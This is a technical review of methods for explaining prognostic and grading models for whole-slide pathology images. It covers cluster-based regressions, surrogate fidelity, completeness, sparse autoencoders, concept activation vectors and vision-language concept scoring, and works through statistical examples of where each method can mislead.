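The shares now appear in the denominator as well, so the weight of each cluster depends on what else is on the slide. Suppose ordinary tissue has a score of 0 and a raw weight of 1, and ominous tissue has a score of 2 and a raw weight of 9. A patient with 1 per cent ominous tissue scores 0.17, one with 10 per cent scores 1.0, and one with 50 per cent scores 1.8. The first ten percentage points add more than the next forty. A straight line cannot fit this curve, even though the clusters are uniform and fully determine the score.

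The score is again a sum, A₁μ₁ + A₂μ₂ + …, if each cluster is weighted by its share of the attention, A, instead of its share of the patches. When 10 per cent of the tissue is ominous, A for that tissue is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Le's counts among the 50 patches with the highest attention are a rough substitute for A.

The drawback of attention totals is that attention is part of the model's own computation. A pathologist can estimate how much of a slide is tumour next to fat but cannot see how much attention that tissue receives. An explanation based on attention totals does not show why the model weights one kind of tissue more heavily than another.

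### A cross-validated surrogate for bone marrow fibrosis

*A vision foundation model approach to quantitative bone marrow fibrosis assessment* (Johnson and Salama, 2026) used both kinds of measurement to explain an attention model that grades fibrosis rather than predicting prognosis. In some blood cancers, fibres build up in the bone marrow, and a silver stain makes them visible. Software laid a grid over each slide, counted how often fibres crossed its lines, and turned the counts into a fibrosis score. Johnson and Salama trained the model to predict this score from the patch embeddings, using 643 slides from 391 patients.

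To explain the network, they grouped the patches into 16 clusters, computing the cluster centres without the test patients. They described each slide by the share of patches and the total attention in each cluster. They then trained a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate another model's predictions, to predict the network's output from these numbers. The surrogate averages the results of many decision trees, so it can fit curved relationships that a linear regression would miss.

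Johnson and Salama used five-fold cross-validation to assess the surrogate's fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the network's predictions. This procedure fits the surrogate on four fifths of the data, predicts the remaining fifth, and repeats until every part has been predicted. It is better than refitting the surrogate in the validation set, because the surrogate never predicts a slide it was trained on. However, the article does not report the result. Its test-set R² values compare the network's predictions with the measured fibrosis scores (0.86 when the score counts all the marrow, 0.87 when it leaves out the fat). These values describe the network's accuracy, and the surrogate's fidelity could be much lower.

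The missing number matters because the rest of the explanation depends on the surrogate. Johnson and Salama ranked the clusters using SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction among its inputs. They note that the resulting values explain the surrogate's approximation and not the network directly. Clusters with dense fibres raised the predicted score, and clusters with much fat or few fibres lowered it. A model that has learned to judge fibrosis should show this pattern, which can be checked because the right answer in a grading task is known in advance. There is no such answer for a prognostic model, so its explanation would rely more on the surrogate's fidelity.

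The network's results also show that a score can drop outside the data used to choose a model. For the version that counts all the marrow, R² was 0.95 in the patients Johnson and Salama used to select the settings and 0.86 in the test patients. Chance differences between the two groups of 96 slides may explain part of the drop, but selecting the settings on the first group very likely contributed.

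### Baselines, intervals and groups of patients

A held-out R² measures how well coefficients fitted on one group of patients predict the scores of another. It can be negative, meaning the equation predicts worse than the average score does. *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) provides code for calculating it and its standard error. When patients have several slides each, all of a patient's slides should stay in the same part of the data. Otherwise, the held-out R² can be too high because the regression is tested on tumours that were also used to fit it.

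Wulczyn and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their R² values. A standard large-sample formula, which assumes roughly normal data, gives 0.57 ± 0.04 and 0.61 ± 0.04 for the ten clusters, so chance could easily account for the difference between the validation sets. Resampling whole patients would give intervals without that assumption. Johnson and Salama report a range of 0.85 to 0.86 for one of their test results, but they obtained it by drawing different patches from the same slides, so it leaves out the variation between slides. The large-sample formula gives about ± 0.05 for their 96 slides, and the true uncertainty is larger still because those slides come from only 59 patients.

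Baselines show how high an R² any reasonable set of features would reach. The simplest baseline assigns patches to clusters at random. With 2,070 patches per patient and 200 clusters, each cluster then holds about ten patches from every patient, and the shares are almost pure noise. An analysis that still finds a high R² contains a mistake, but this test is easy to pass. Clusters based only on the average colour of each patch would be a harder baseline. If they reached 0.60, an R² of 0.73 for clusters of visually similar tissue would be much weaker evidence that the model responds to tissue structure. Repeatedly drawing ten of the 200 real clusters at random would also show how much stepwise selection raises the R². The colorectal study reports none of these baselines.

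R² can also come largely from a difference between groups. The colorectal model gives higher scores to patients with affected lymph nodes, who make up stage III. Suppose the two stages are equally common and their average scores differ by one overall standard deviation. A feature that only marks the stage would then have an R² of 0.25 overall and 0 within each stage. Wulczyn and colleagues report the model's AUC separately for stages II and III, but R² only for all patients together. Separate R² values would show whether the clusters account for differences in score between patients in the same stage.

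Dividing patients by the risk score itself needs more care, because it shrinks the variation that R² compares errors against. If the scores are spread evenly, each quarter of the patients has only a sixteenth of the total variance. An equation with an R² of 0.80 overall, and errors of the same size everywhere, would have an R² of −2.2 within each quarter, even though its predictions would be no worse. For groups like these, the typical error in units of the score is easier to interpret.

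### Agreement in rank

Doctors mostly use a risk score to rank patients, but R² also depends on the distances between scores. Spearman's rank correlation removes these distances by replacing each value with its rank. In the five-patient example, R² and the rank correlation are both 0.90. If E's score rises from 1 to 10, the order and the rank correlation stay the same, but R² falls to 0.61.

The opposite error, a high R² despite poor ranking, is more worrying. Suppose four patients have 1, 2, 3 and 4 per cent of a cluster and scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, while a fifth has 40 per cent and a score of 40. R² is 0.98 because the line passes close to the extreme patient. The rank correlation is 0, and among the other four patients the cluster predicts the reverse of the true order. Features such as TAF are vulnerable to this error because many patients have none of it and its patches score far above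 all others. Reporting both measures or plotting predicted scores against actual ones would reveal the problem.

R² also depends on the score's scale. Le's regression predicted a probability of death, whereas Wulczyn and colleagues predicted an unbounded score. Converting one into the other keeps the same ranks but changes R², which is another reason not to compare the two studies' R² values directly.

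For roughly normal data, R² can be converted into the percentage of patient pairs that the regression puts in the same order as the model does. Random ordering would give 50 per cent. An R² of 0.18, the value for the clinical variables, corresponds to about 64 per cent, 0.57 to about 77 per cent, and 0.80 to about 85 per cent.

### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a different measure for models that sort inputs into classes. They split the network at an intermediate layer and describe each input only by how strongly its parts match a set of concepts. A small added network, g, converts these concept scores back into values for the intermediate layer. The remaining layers of the original model then make a prediction. Completeness is the accuracy recovered in this way, relative to the model's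 own:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts − chance accuracy) / (model's accuracy − chance accuracy)

If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, predictions from the concept scores are right 80 per cent of the time and guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, completeness is (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75. Yeh and colleagues keep the original model's later layers so that the measure takes the model's structure into account, and because training only g takes less computation. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) explains that if the concept scores aren't enough to recover the model's output, the model is probably using information that the concepts do not capture.

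Unlike a linear regression, g can represent combinations of concepts. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose output depends on whether an odd or even number of independent yes-or-no concepts is present. Completeness is 1 with all the concepts but falls to 0 if any one is left out, because the others give no information about the output. A linear regression on all the concepts would have an R² of 0, although they determine the output completely. A low linear R² can therefore mean that the equation has the wrong form. This is a concern for models with attention or further non-linear layers, but not for the colorectal model, which adds up its patches.

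Yeh and colleagues also divide the credit among the concepts, by averaging what each one adds over every possible order of entry. The same method would improve on stepwise selection. Suppose cluster A alone has an R² of 0.40, cluster B alone 0.38, and both together 0.42. Stepwise selection gives A 0.40 and B 0.02. Averaging over the two orders gives A 0.22 and B 0.20, which better reflects how similar the two clusters are. For ten clusters, this would take only 1,023 regressions.

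*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that training g, which can take a long time, is unnecessary when there is one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction. The main term of the score then reduces to how often one can correctly guess the model's prediction from the concept. Suppose 30 per cent of patients have necrosis, and the model predicts death for 90 per cent of them and for 20 per cent of the others. Guessing "death" for patients with necrosis and "survival" for the rest matches the model's prediction in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 83 per cent of patients.

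The original definition, however, measures accuracy against the true labels rather than the model's predictions, so it is a weaker test of an explanation than it looks. Suppose a model and a set of concepts each predict survival correctly for 80 per cent of patients, but make their mistakes on different patients. Completeness is still 1, even though their predictions disagree for 40 per cent of the patients.

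The colorectal study suggests how large this gap can be in prognosis. Accuracy has no direct equivalent for survival times, but the five-year AUC can replace it, with 0.5 as chance. The amount of TAF alone has an AUC of 0.661 in the first validation set and 0.682 in the second, compared with 0.698 and 0.686 for the model. By analogy with completeness, this one feature recovers 81 and 98 per cent of the model's performance above chance. In stage III patients of the second set, it recovers more than 100 per cent, with an AUC of 0.682 against the model's 0.655, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. Yet TAF is one of the ten clusters that together explain only 57 and 61 per cent of the variance in the model's scores, so TAF alone cannot explain more than that. A feature can match the performance of a model that predicts survival only moderately well and still rank many patients quite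 differently.

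## Concepts found in the model's own representation

The clusters in the colorectal study came from a separate network, so they could miss distinctions that the prognostic model makes. Takagi and colleagues, studying liver tissue, instead used the activations of the model being explained, which are the numbers its layers compute for each patch. Any difference between patches that affects the score must also appear in these activations. Such methods break the activations down into recurring components, which a person then tries to name.

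### From clusters to sparse features

In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues introduced an early version, ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), for classifiers of everyday photographs. ACE cuts images of one class into segments, passes each segment through the network and groups the resulting activations with k-means, so its objective is the same as in the colorectal study. It then estimates each group's importance from how the class score changes when an activation moves in that group's direction.

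K-means puts every segment in exactly one group, which is awkward when a segment contains two things. In 2023 Thomas Fel and colleagues replaced it with non-negative matrix factorisation in a method called CRAFT. This describes each activation hᵢ as a sum of K shared directions d₁ to d_K, in amounts uᵢ₁ to uᵢ_K, and chooses the directions and amounts to minimise

‖h₁ − (u₁₁d₁ + … + u₁_K d_K)‖² + … + ‖hₙ − (uₙ₁d₁ + … + uₙ_K d_K)‖²

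The directions and amounts can't contain negative numbers, so one component can't cancel another, and the components tend to look like parts of the image. The activations must also be non-negative, which holds for many layers of older image networks but not for the embeddings of most current pathology networks.

Much of the recent work on tissue uses sparse autoencoders, which drop this requirement and allow far more components. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to copy its input by way of a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. *SCALE* (2026), a paper on explaining whole-slide models, turns the 1,536 numbers of each UNI2-h embedding into 12,288 features. For an embedding h, the two steps are

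z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_L d_L

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, L is the number of features and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the average over patches of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_L)

The penalty λ increases the loss for every active feature, so each patch ends up with only a few. Another version has no penalty and keeps only the largest activations, for example 16, and sets the rest to zero.

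An example shows how the three objectives differ. Suppose a layer produces three numbers per patch: (3, 0, 3) for pure fat, (3, 3, 0) for pure tumour, and (3, 1, 2) for a patch with twice as much fat as tumour. The two pure patches are the k-means centres. The other two methods use the directions (1, 0, 1) for fat and (1, 1, 0) for tumour, with λ = 0.6.

| Method | Description of the mixed patch | Squared error |
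|---|---|---|
| k-means | fat | 2 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 2 × fat + 1 × tumour | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, at the lowest possible loss | 1.9 × fat + 0.9 × tumour | 0.06 |

K-means misses the tumour entirely. The sparse autoencoder captures it but slightly underestimates both amounts, because shrinking them reduces the sparsity penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error.

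The result changes if the dictionary, as researchers call the set of directions, includes another feature. Suppose the new feature has the same length as the others and points along (3, 1, 2), so that it stands for tumour mixed with fat. Describing the patch by this feature alone lowers the loss from 1.74 to 1.54, and the separate fat and tumour features are both zero at the minimum. A large dictionary can therefore give a common combination its own feature, which is useful if the combination matters for prognosis, as TAF seems to. The drawback is that the fat feature is then zero on a patch that is mostly fat.

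### A good reconstruction can lose the prediction

Researchers report two easily confused measures of a dictionary's success. Reconstruction R² is the fraction of the variation between embeddings that the dictionary reproduces, counting every embedding dimension equally. The other measure is how much of the prediction is preserved when only the dictionary's features are kept.

For a model whose last layer computes β · h, the score splits into

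β · h = z₁(β · d₁) + … + z_L(β · d_L) + β · (h − ĥ)

The last term is the part of the score that the dictionary misses, and it depends on the direction of the reconstruction errors as well as their size. Suppose 94 per cent of the variance between embeddings lies in directions that do not affect the last layer's output, and 6 per cent lies along β. A dictionary that reproduces only the 94 per cent has a reconstruction R² of 0.94 but gives every patient the same score, whereas a single feature along β reproduces the scores perfectly with an R² of only 0.06.

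In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI images. The embeddings came from two networks, BiomedParse, which is trained on biomedical images, and the general-purpose DINOv3. The prediction tasks were anatomical, not prognostic, and the dataset excludes diseased cases. Reconstruction R² reached 0.941 for BiomedParse, and ten features retained 87.8 per cent of the full embedding's AUC.

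That second figure overstates how much performance the ten features preserve. The full embedding had an AUC of 0.907, so the ten features reached about 0.80. Random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would already keep 55 per cent of the full embedding's AUC. Measured from chance, as completeness is, the ten features recover about 73 per cent of the performance. The best full dictionary for BiomedParse kept 90.2 per cent of the AUC, or 78 per cent measured from chance, so most of the loss comes from the dictionary and not from the restriction to ten features.

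Reconstruction R² and retained AUC also ranked the networks differently. DINOv3's embeddings were harder to reconstruct, with an R² between 0.649 and 0.841, yet its best dictionary kept more of the AUC (93.0 per cent). As a control, Wesp and colleagues ran the procedure on a version of BiomedParse with random weights. Reconstruction R² still reached 0.915 in some settings, while the AUC stayed between 0.606 and 0.651. The dictionary may not have caused the low AUC, since an untrained network probably holds little anatomical information to keep. But the control shows that a high reconstruction R² is not evidence that the features are meaningful.

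In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) decomposed a model that reads a patient's health record as a sequence of coded events, such as laboratory results and drugs. In one intensive-care dataset, the dictionary for a middle layer reproduced 89.5 per cent of the variance. When they used the first 48 hours of records to predict death in hospital, the AUC was 0.914 with the original activations and 0.836 with the sparse features, which was worse than counting the events in the record (0.864). In a second intensive-care dataset, the AUC fell much less, from 0.880 to 0.871.

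With the complete records, the sparse features did better than the original activations in both datasets, with AUCs above 0.99. But complete records include events such as the withdrawal of treatment, which almost reveal the outcome. Sparse features may detect a few decisive events well but combine many weak signs poorly. If so, prognosis from tissue would be difficult for them, because no single structure on a slide determines whether the patient will survive.

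Such tests usually train a new classifier on the sparse features, so even a good result only partly helps to explain the model under study. It shows that the features contain the information, but the new classifier may use that information differently from the model. A stricter test feeds the reconstruction ĥ to the model's own last layers, much as completeness does, and compares each patient's new score with the original.

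### Applications to tumour slides

Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR-HPV*, returned to k-means, but in the representation of a trained attention model. The model's main task is not prognostic. It predicts from a slide whether a head and neck cancer is associated with human papillomavirus (HPV), using 106 slides from 102 patients. The embeddings come from a general pathology network, and the attention model transforms them before pooling. Qin and colleagues clustered these transformed embeddings into ten concepts. One version treats all patches equally, and the other weights each patch's squared distance by its attention α:

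α₁‖h₁ − μ(1)‖² + … + αₙ‖hₙ − μ(n)‖²

In attention-weighted clustering, a patch with ten times the average attention influences its cluster centre as much as ten average patches. A clinician identified five of the concepts, including basaloid tumour, which was more common in HPV-positive slides, and keratinising tumour, which was more common in HPV-negative slides. Both associations were already known. The difference between the two groups was clear when concept shares were weighted by attention, but only modest when every patch counted equally.

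Qin and colleagues tested how much of the prediction the concepts preserve by adding up each slide's shares of the concepts that were more common in HPV-positive training slides. This sum had an AUC of 0.889 for the unweighted concepts and 0.843 for the attention-weighted ones, compared with 0.863 for the model itself. Clusters of the original embeddings, before the attention model transformed them, reached 0.847. The standard deviations between test folds were about 0.1, so these AUCs are not a clear reason to prefer the model's own representation. A better reason is that its clusters separated HPV-positive from HPV-negative tissue more cleanly.

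As with completeness, similar performance doesn't guarantee similar predictions. In an outside collection containing only HPV-negative tumours, the model classified 70 per cent of cases correctly and the unweighted concepts 90 per cent. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts are robust. But to score that much higher, the concepts must have contradicted the model in at least 19 per cent of cases, which is a failure of fidelity in an explanation of the model.

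In a secondary test, the attention-weighted concepts predicted survival with an AUC of 0.785, compared with 0.840 for the original representation, and survivors had more of the basaloid concept. However, Qin and colleagues derived the concepts from a model trained only on HPV status, and patients with HPV-positive tumours are known to live longer. The concepts may therefore predict survival largely because they indicate HPV, and they don't explain a model trained on survival.

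*Explainable histomorphology-based survival prediction of glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype* applies a sparse autoencoder to a survival model trained on 720 patients with an aggressive brain tumour. The model separates patients who died within 180 days from those who lived at least 360 days (AUC 0.67). It scores every patch and takes an attention-weighted average, so each patch's contribution is known exactly. The study selected patches by these contributions and looked for the sparse features active in them. Three neuropathologists sorted the resulting patterns into seven groups. Some matched known prognostic signs, and others were unexpected and possibly related to surgery. The extent of the operation affects survival and could also affect which tissue ends up on the slide, so a surgery-related feature might reflect which surgery was possible more than it reflects the tumour itself.

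The autoencoder in this study learned its features from other glioblastoma slides. It works on the embeddings that the survival model receives as input, which training on survival did not change. The features therefore describe information available to the survival model, and only the selection of patches connects them to what the model responds to.

The same is true of the embeddings that Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used in *EXPOSE*, which also has a prognostic task, predicting relapse within five years of prostate cancer surgery. They used an autoencoder to expand 768-number embeddings of small tissue samples into 3,840 sparse features, averaged these over each sample, and trained a new linear classifier on the averages. On images from the two scanners used to train the autoencoder, its AUC was 0.693, slightly above the 0.684 of a classifier trained on the original embeddings.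 On images made with other preparation or scanning methods, its AUC was slightly below that of the original-embedding classifier, at 0.609 against 0.614.

The main purpose was to find features that reflect the scanner rather than the patient. Witte and colleagues had images of the same samples from both scanners, so they could train a second classifier to tell the scanners apart. They then zeroed the features with the largest weights for one scanner and retrained the relapse classifier. Removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features raised the AUC under the unfamiliar conditions to 0.622, although the classifier did worse on unusually thin sections than it had with the original embeddings.

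On the familiar scanners, the AUC after this removal was 0.692, almost the same as with all the features. About nine tenths of the dictionary was therefore unnecessary, including features that the full classifier may have weighted heavily. The most heavily weighted features represent one of several ways to predict relapse about equally well from the same embeddings.

### Different features on every run

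A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers, and different starts can lead to different dictionaries. Sainsbury and colleagues trained theirs with three random seeds and counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a feature from another run. Only 21 per cent of features recurred. They cite 30 per cent for language models and suggest that their model's smaller size and narrower vocabulary explain the difference. Both figures come from sequences of codes or words, so the rate for tissue images could differ.

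The features that recurred did not match by chance, since two random directions in the 384-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.05 and almost never reach 0.7. The features that did not recur may also be meaningful. In the example with fat and tumour, one dictionary might have a separate feature for each and another a feature for the mixture. Both could reconstruct the patches well, so the overall fit can be stable while the list of features changes. If an analyst picked the ten features that best reproduce a risk score, and these recurred at the average rate, only about two would recur in another run. Strongly predictive features may well recur more often, but this needs checking in each study.

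A few broad clusters are probably more stable than thousands of narrow features. Qin and colleagues found that their concepts largely persisted when they used 5 or 15 clusters instead of 10, with scores above 0.96 on both their measures of persistence. This doesn't test whether the concepts persist across random starts, but the result is better than Le's, whose R² varied widely with the number of clusters.

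Even a feature that recurs may not respond to everything its name covers. People usually name a feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most, so they don't see similar inputs that fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this in language models. They gave a text generator examples that activated a feature, asked it for ten similar texts, and measured sensitivity as the share of new texts that also activated the feature. Among 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human raters confirmed that the missed texts were similar, judging 79 per cent of them indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that did activate the feature.

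Six per cent of interpretable features is not a large share, but Tian and colleagues calculated it after excluding rare features and those that depended on a longer context, which left about a fifth of the features they sampled from this dictionary. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause, shown in the fat and tumour example, is that a specific feature activates in place of the general one.

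In a prognostic explanation, low sensitivity distorts the measured amount of a concept. If a feature named "tumour next to fat" responds to only half of such patches, its average over a slide will be too low, and the error will be larger for some patients than for others. A pathologist who estimates the same tissue by eye would then rank patients differently, even though the name is right for every patch that activates the feature.

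### Looking for concepts nobody has listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such faults matter less for some purposes than for others. They accept that sparse autoencoders have done poorly when the concept is known in advance. In one evaluation they describe, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on sparse features did no better than those trained on a language model's original activations. This is expected, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original. The successes they cite come from tasks whose goal is to find the concept, such as learning what makes people click on a headline. They call such concepts "unknown", meaning that the researcher could not have said beforehand which one would matter, even if it is familiar once found.

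Prognosis fits this description well. Pathologists have long recognised tumour cells and fat, but they did not list TAF as a prognostic sign. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, point out the drawback that sparse features come without labels, so a pathologist has to name them. Their method starts from a bank of named concepts instead.

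Peng and colleagues note that once a feature has a name, researchers can label the data for the concept directly and no longer need the feature's activations. If the feature was unreliable, the labelled data will show it. Instability therefore does little harm to a concept that passes this check, even if another random seed would not have led to it.

This defence covers false suggestions but not missed concepts. Nobody labels data for a concept that never appeared, so a single run cannot show that a model ignores some kind of tissue. Repeating the training makes a miss less likely. If each run had a one in five chance of producing a certain feature, ten runs would have an 89 per cent chance of producing it at least once.

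Checking a concept also takes much more work in pathology than it does for headlines, which a language model can label by the thousand. A pathologist has to score the concept on many slides from patients whose outcomes are known, and a large dictionary supplies many candidates. If none of 3,840 features were related to relapse, about 192 would still pass a test at the usual 5 per cent level. Recurrence across seeds is therefore a useful filter before a pathologist scores any candidates, even if a discovery doesn't require it.

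The defence is weakest when the aim is to audit the model, because labelled slides can't establish that the model computes its score from the concept. To find out how much a feature contributes, an auditor has to rely on its activations and direction, which change from one run to the next.

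## Scoring a model against a list of named concepts

Another approach is to choose the concepts first and look for their directions in the model's representation. The names then don't depend on what a clustering run or a sparse autoencoder produces. However, the explanation can only include concepts on the list, and each name needs a reliable link to the images.

### Concepts defined by example images

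Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) made this link with example images in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To define the concept "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and passes both through the trained network. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures. For one set of concepts, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.

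The next step is to find out how the output changes when an image's activations h move slightly along v. This is the directional derivative:

sensitivity = ∇f(h) · v

Here f is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and ∇f(h) lists how fast the output changes with each number in h. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of a class's images that have a positive sensitivity. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra output for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its mean score differs significantly from 0.5.

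They also tested the method where the right answer was roughly known. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, varied how often the caption was wrong, and then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see which had relied on the words. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps from two of these networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52 per cent of the time.

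In one example, a network graded eye damage from diabetes on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions of grade 1 were sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This fits the fact that the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2.

In many prognostic models, the last layer computes β · z from the pooled embedding z. The sensitivity at that layer is then β · v for every patient, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, and the size of β · v is more informative. A model can also be highly sensitive to a concept that explains none of the variance in its output, if all patients have that concept in equal amounts.

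Medical features such as the size of cell nuclei are often a matter of degree, and sorting images into "large nuclei" and "random" discards most of that information. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the classifier with a linear regression that predicts the feature's measured value from the network's activations. The regression coefficients form the concept vector, which in this example points towards larger nuclei. Their network distinguished tumour from other tissue in patches of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The concepts were six measurements of nuclei, taken from 300 breast tissue patches in which the nuclei had already been outlined.

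They summarised each concept as

Br = R² × (average sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

and rescaled the results so that the largest was 1 or −1. R² is the fit of the regression for the measurement, so Br is low for concepts that the layer barely represents. Greater contrast in the nuclear texture raised the tumour output for 75 per cent of patches (Br = 0.25). Greater correlation between neighbouring pixels raised it for only 10 per cent (Br = −1). Two measures of shape had a Br close to 0.

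Br does not measure the size of an effect, because doubling every sensitivity doubles both the average and the standard deviation and leaves Br unchanged. R² is informative only for patches left out of the regression, because even the last hidden layer of this type of network has 2,048 numbers, enough to fit almost any measurement on 300 patches.

Both methods need new labels or measurements for every concept. According to Innani and colleagues, concept-based methods remain underused in pathology because expert annotations are expensive and experts often disagree.

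### Text in place of examples

Vision-language models remove most of this work. Researchers train them on images with captions, so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. A phrase such as "necrosis" then has an embedding in the same space as the patches, and its similarity to a patch is

sᵢⱼ = (hᵢ · tⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖tⱼ‖)

where hᵢ is the embedding of patch i and tⱼ that of term j. This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way. Nobody has to label any patches, and adding a concept means typing a phrase. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) used such similarities to build a classifier that recognises slides with tumour, and averaged each concept's contribution over the training slides to get a global explanation.

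However, the similarities do not depend on the model under study. Innani and colleagues point out that vision-language models mainly describe what is in an image, not what drives a particular prediction such as survival. Explaining an existing model requires combining the similarities with something the model computes.

### SAGE: 25 terms and the model's attention

Lamane and colleagues use the attention weights for this. Their method, SAGE, leaves a trained survival model unchanged and scores each patient for 25 terms chosen with a pathologist's guidance. The terms include cell types such as lymphocytes and adipocytes (fat cells), descriptions such as "mitotic figures" (dividing cells), and wider patterns such as necrosis. To make the results less dependent on wording, the method averages each term's embedding over 22 phrasings. A patient's score for term j is

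Sⱼ = a₁s₁ⱼ + a₂s₂ⱼ + … + aₙsₙⱼ

where aᵢ is the model's attention to patch i. Suppose a slide has three patches with attention 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their similarities to "necrosis" are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. The score is 0.24, compared with 0.17 if every patch counted equally.

SAGE then calculates the rank correlation r between Sⱼ and the model's predicted survival across test patients. A positive r means patients with more of the concept tend to get a better predicted outcome. Lamane and colleagues did this for seven cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, with 246 to 1,014 patients each. The main experiments used vision and text embeddings from CONCH, a vision-language model for pathology.

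On average, epithelial cells had the most favourable association and necrosis the most adverse. The clearest results were for clear-cell kidney cancer, where the survival model was also most accurate. Endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, had a correlation of 0.83 with predicted survival, plasma cells 0.55 and angiogenesis (the growth of blood vessels) 0.47. Patients whose kidney tumours have an angiogenic molecular profile are known to do better, so the positive correlations for endothelial cells and angiogenesis make sense. But small blood vessels are also part of the textbook appearance of this cancer, so the score may partly measure how typical the tumour looks.

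SAGE calculates each correlation separately and does not report how much of the variation in the predictions the 25 terms explain together. The squares of the three kidney correlations (0.69, 0.30 and 0.22) add up to more than 1, so the three scores must overlap, as one would expect at least for endothelial cells and angiogenesis. A regression on all 25 scores would give the combined R².

The names can also mislead. Hypercellularity, an unusually high density of cells, had the second most favourable association, although it can be a sign of a fast-growing tumour. When Lamane and colleagues looked at patches with high attention and high scores for this term, they found dense groups of immune cells, which would explain the favourable association. Without seeing the patches, a reader could easily have misinterpreted it.

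To test whether attention matters, they recalculated the scores with equal weights for all patches. Attention made the correlation stronger in 75 per cent of the 175 pairs of concept and cancer type, and |r| rose by 0.07 on average. They take this as evidence that attention-weighted scores explain the model's predictions better.

Some of this increase would probably occur for any list of words. In the main experiments, CONCH supplies the embeddings for both the survival model and the concept scores. If the patch embeddings all have the same length, Sⱼ is proportional to tⱼ · z, where z is the pooled embedding from which the model makes its prediction. With equal weights, the score comes from an average that the model does not use for its prediction. Correlations should therefore usually be stronger with attention, even for terms unrelated to pathology. Repeating the comparison with unrelated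 words would show how much of the 0.07 is specific to these 25 terms.

### Equal accuracy and weak models

Lamane and colleagues also tested whether their list contains enough information to predict survival. They trained a new survival model that represents each patch only by its similarities to the terms. This text-only model had an average C-index of 0.625, the same as the image model's. It did better in four cancer types and worse in three.

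The similarities predict survival about as well as the image embeddings do, but this does not show that the image model uses the 25 concepts. The text-only model has its own attention and weights, and, as with completeness, equally accurate models can make different predictions. Two models with a C-index of 0.625 would agree on only 53 per cent of patient pairs if their mistakes were independent. The article does not compare the two models' predictions patient by patient.

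The text-only model also receives 550 similarities per patch rather than 25, one for each of the 22 phrasings of each term. Small differences between the similarities for a term's phrasings may carry information about the patch that has little to do with the term's meaning. Performance also depends on the vision-language model. With similarities from MUSK, another such model for pathology, the C-index for kidney cancer fell from 0.740 to 0.595.

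In *Evaluating Foundation Models with Pathological Concept Learning for Kidney Cancer* (2025), Gao, Wang and colleagues give an even clearer example of equal accuracy. They used a language model to extract 30 yes-or-no concepts from the pathology reports of 775 patients. A Cox regression on these concepts had a C-index of 0.707, and an image model built on CONCH had 0.702. The regression did not use the images, and its concepts include the tumour's size in centimetres, which no single patch can show. The matching C-indices therefore don't show that the image model works by measuring the tumour.

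When Gao and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels with a network's estimates of the same concepts, the C-index rose to between 0.714 and 0.725 for three of the four image networks they tried. They suggest that the estimates may retain information from the image that the labels lack. A concept score can thus predict survival partly through information that its name does not describe. The same could be true of SAGE's similarities.

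Similarly accurate models can also have different explanations. Lamane and colleagues trained survival models on embeddings from UNI2, a network without a text component, and used CONCH to score the patches against the terms. For kidney cancer, the concepts ranked in almost the same order as for the CONCH-based model (rank correlation 0.98). For breast cancer, the rank correlation was only 0.31, although the C-indices were similar (0.659 and 0.612). The two breast cancer models may rely on different tissue, or the correlations used to rank the concepts may be too noisy to be reliable.

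The bladder cancer model predicts little better than chance (C-index 0.53), which raises a different problem. Like R², SAGE's correlations do not depend on whether the model's predictions are accurate. If a model ranked patients purely by the amount of fat on the slide, SAGE would correctly report a correlation near 1 for adipocytes, but we would learn nothing about bladder cancer from it.

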